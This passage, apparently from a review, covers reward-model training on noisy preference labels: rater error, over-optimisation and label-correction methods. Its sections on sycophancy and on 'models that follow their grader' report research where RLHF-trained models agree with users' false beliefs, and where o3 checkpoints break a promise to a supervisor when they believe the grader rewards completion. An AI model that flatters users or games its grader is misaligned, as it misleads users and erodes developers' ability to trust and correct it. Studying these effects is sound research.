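Random mistakes by raters do less harm as the number of comparisons grows. If raters press the wrong button 20% of the time, an 80% preference appears in the labels as 68%, and the difference in reward between the two answers shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. The better answer still gets the higher reward, and two equally preferred answers still split 50–50. More comparisons don't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for warmth, and about 1,100 are enough to distinguish a 53% preference from 50%.

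*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) tested how much label noise a reward model can tolerate. Raters had marked the strength of each preference on a seven-level scale, from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). The researchers changed a share of the training labels, either moving each of these labels one level up or down with equal probability or replacing it with a random level. They then tested the models on RewardBench, a set of unaltered comparisons on which guessing scores about 0.5.

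| Labels changed | Score when labels moved one level | Score when labels were replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

Afsharrad and colleagues' experiment does not test their conclusion that their method absorbs systematic biases. The one-level changes they call "systematic shift noise" moved labels in both directions equally often, so the errors had no consistent direction. A one-level change can also turn a slight preference into a tie but can never reverse it. A test of systematic error would have moved every label towards, say, the longer answer.

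The results for random replacement are more informative. The reward model still learned a good deal when half its labels were randomly replaced. The researchers say that performance with 25% of labels replaced matches the clean baseline. This is true on a second benchmark (0.655 against 0.654), but the RewardBench score fell by about four points.

Estimates of the error in real preference data vary widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a program to flag suspicious labels in five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. Such programs flag labels that conflict with a model's predictions, so a flagged choice may be a reasonable minority view. They are also likely to miss a bias that most raters share, as with the shrunken face masks.

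### Could raters' working conditions bias their choices?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters working under sustained psychological strain develop a shared bias towards answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation.

The paper derives what would follow if this were true. If 20% of choices come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer, the overall preference moves by 3 points, from 50% to 53%. The shift is the same whether or not the raters influence each other. Correlation between raters causes a separate problem, which is that their choices contain less information than their number suggests. The paper uses a standard formula for this:

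effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of raters, n is the size of each group working under the same conditions, and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of raters is about 48.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these inputs as illustrations and did not measure any of them. Their formula for the language model's odds assumes a perfectly fitted reward model and ideal training. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence from people who compare answers, and none that strain changes how those people choose.

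A company with timestamps and rater identities could test the hypothesis by checking whether a rater's choices drift during a session as the rater sees more distressing prompts, even after controlling for the topic and for changes in the instructions. If there is no such drift, the hypothesis loses support.

### Agreement with the user

The bias with the best recent evidence is sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when training makes it more common. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then, for a given prompt, the change in the share of agreeing answers is

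Cov(g, e^(r/λ)) / E[e^(r/λ)]

with both terms calculated over the starting model's answers. Sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(r/λ) than correcting ones. Because the exponential gives great weight to high rewards, a few agreeing answers with extreme rewards can be enough, even if correcting answers have the higher reward on average.

The size of the change also depends on the starting model. Suppose agreement adds 0.12 to the reward and λ is 0.1. If the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, training raises this to 45%. If it agrees only 1% of the time, training raises this to about 3%. The raters' bias therefore changes a model's answers less when the model already confidently rejects the false belief.

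The researchers then measured how public reward models score answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken suggestion or a user's unjustified challenge to a previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

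Those averages predicted the effect of optimisation. As N grew, best-of-N selection chose agreeing answers more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. A language model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic overall than the model it started from.

This is good evidence that errors in a reward model affect behaviour, but it doesn't establish how much of the error came from raters. A reward model may favour a false answer because raters liked agreement or because it doesn't detect that the answer is false. To support the link to raters, Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to choose answers matching the user's beliefs after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who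 wrote the prompt rates the answers, since that person may hold the mistaken belief expressed in it.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that endorse a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep sycophancy at the starting model's level, and they prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.12. To apply it, the developer needs a reliable way to detect both agreement and false beliefs, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training.

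*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Models with less capacity, or with less freedom to depart from the starting model, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

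### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means training a model so hard on a proxy reward that true quality starts to fall. Gao and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model in place of human raters because measuring human preferences precisely enough would have taken too many labels. They trained smaller proxy reward models on comparisons that the gold model had labelled. As they optimised against a proxy, its score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

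For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, that is a divergence of about 20, and by about 148 the whole gain has disappeared. A developer who sees only the proxy's score gets no warning at either point.

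The 2024 work found that the problem also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. The same curve fit their results, with GPT-4's judgements used as the gold score.

Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how the results depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. Suppose true quality varies between answers with a standard deviation of σ. After M comparisons, and with a divergence of at most K, the gain in quality can be no greater than

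σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on data has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and say nothing about the rest, and the best of 2M random draws from a normal distribution is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average.

The limit therefore rises very slowly with extra data. If p is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises it by a factor of only about 1.4. The formula also implies that the divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A budget larger than this adds no benefit and risks over-optimisation.

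The researchers tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The same scaling holds when raters choose at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, although the gain can be smaller. But the theory assumes raters' choices depend only on true quality, so it doesn't cover raters who consistently favour length or agreement.

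### Models that follow their grader

So far the language model has inherited errors without representing their source. A more capable model might instead work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. Developers can't detect this from ordinary behaviour, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows their intentions act the same way when the grader rewards what they intended.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leadership by changing what a model believed about each. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, while in the other these preferences were reversed. They gave both copies a coding task that could be completed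 only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The models came from different points in a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
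| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's behaviour depended far more on its beliefs about the grader. Across 14 coding evaluations of harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, the model's tendency to follow the grader over users or developers also rose on average during the run. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other. A separate model trained to cheat on tests was more than twice as sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences as the original model.

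A model of this kind could therefore reproduce a grader's mistakes even where it has the information to recognise them. If it predicted that graders would reward agreement, it could agree with a user on a new topic with no biased labels in the training data. Correcting the labels might not remove this tendency to follow the grader, because following an accurate grader also earns a high reward.

Højmark and colleagues themselves supplied the beliefs about the grader and did not vary the accuracy of the labels in the original training, so the experiment does not show that o3 learned any rater's errors. The checkpoints also lacked safety training, so the percentages are not estimates for the released model.

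### Dropping or correcting suspicious labels

The simplest way to deal with bad preference labels is to remove them. The optimal-transport method, SelectiveRM, does this by comparing labels on similar answers. Optimal transport matches two sets of points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. In SelectiveRM, one set contains the answers with their recorded labels and the other contains answers with the reward model's predictions. The distance between two points is large if the answers differ in meaning or if the label and the prediction disagree. The method matches only a chosen share of the data and ignores the rest, so it tends to leave out labels that contradict those on similar answers.

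The developer has to choose that share, ideally one minus the error rate. The method also assumes that correct labels are more consistent than wrong ones, and its creators warn that it may fail if errors resemble systematic patterns, as they do when raters share a bias. If 70% of the labels on some type of answer wrongly favour agreement, the correct 30% look suspicious, and removing them would make the bias worse.

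*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses outside evidence, in the form of a small set of answers with trustworthy labels. The method applies to labels on single answers, such as a "like", and not to comparisons. A neural network estimates the detection rate s and the false-label rate f for each answer, and these rates are used to correct its label, as with arrests. The method adjusts the network until the corrected labels, together with the meanings of the answers, resemble the trustworthy set. It then trains the reward model with a noise-corrected loss.

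The researchers set aside 5% of the training data as trustworthy and added artificial errors to the rest. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the original test labels that each reward model explained. A negative value means the model's predictions were worse than always predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
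| SelectiveRM | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all answers | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Estimating a separate error rate for each answer improved the results substantially, though the researchers had designed the artificial errors to vary between answers. CleanRM had the best R² of all the methods tested, but not the lowest average absolute error on any of the three datasets. A language model trained with CleanRM's rewards scored 0.79 on HarmBench, a safety test, compared with 0.67 without any correction.

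These results show that CleanRM can undo errors added to a dataset, but not that it can remove biases already there, because the original labels were treated as correct in both training and testing. To remove those biases, a developer would need trustworthy labels from people who don't share them. The method also requires s to exceed f for every answer, a condition that fails if, for some type of answer, raters are more likely to approve a bad one than a good one.

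### Combining a few human labels with many from a model

Developers can also use prediction-powered inference in training to cancel the biases in a language model's labels, but the small human-labelled sample limits how stable the correction is. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) accept some bias in exchange for more stable training.

Training improves a model in small steps, each based on an estimate of the direction that would reduce its loss. Let B be the bias in that direction when it comes from the language model's labels. Let S/n be the variance that remains in the unbiased estimate with n human labels, however many model labels the developer adds. With plentiful model labels, the best weight for the human correction is

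a = B² / (B² + S/n)

and the expected squared error is a × S/n. Suppose S/n is 0.01. If B is 0.05, the best weight is 0.2 and the error is 0.002, a fifth of what full correction would give. If B is 0.3, the weight is 0.9 and the error is 0.009, so almost full correction is best.

ABC-Align adjusts the weights during training, and Frankel and colleagues report better results than earlier methods when human labels are scarce. But B measures only how much the model's labels disagree with the human labels. If people and the language model both favour long answers, B can be close to zero even though both sets of labels are wrong, and the method will rely mainly on the model's labels. ABC-Align therefore suits developers who trust their human labels but have too few of them.

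### Labels for individual steps of reasoning

Some reward models score each step of a solution to a maths problem. Having people label every step is expensive, so developers often generate the labels automatically. They have a language model continue the solution several times from a given step and label the step correct if any continuation reaches the right answer.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two errors in this procedure. A wrong step gets a positive label if the language model later fixes the mistake, and a correct step gets a negative label if every continuation from it goes wrong. The first error can be common. If each continuation has a 10% chance of recovering from a wrong step, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight will recover. A language model that is better at correcting itself therefore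 produces worse labels for wrong steps.

Their remedy has two stages. First, another language model checks whether a successful continuation explicitly corrected the step. If it did, the continuation no longer counts as evidence that the step was right. Second, the researchers train a reward model on the remaining labels, replace any label that differs greatly from the model's score with that score, and train again. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, the average F1 score, which combines performance on correct and incorrect solutions, rose from 30.4 to 44.3 after the first stage and to 57.4 after the second.

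The second stage assumes that few wrong labels remain, and therefore that a label is probably wrong if the model strongly disagrees with it. The researchers' own check of the labels gives little support for this assumption. On steps that people had also labelled, the first stage raised the accuracy of the automatic labels only from 66.5% to 69.3% for the language model used to create the training data. The gain on ProcessBench suggests that relabelling helped anyway, but a model that revises its own labels can also reinforce its mistakes.

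The practical benefit was smaller. When the researchers used the reward model to choose the best of eight solutions, 75.9% of the final answers were correct, up from 71.5% with the uncorrected labels. Taking the most common answer among the eight, without a reward model, gave 75.8%.
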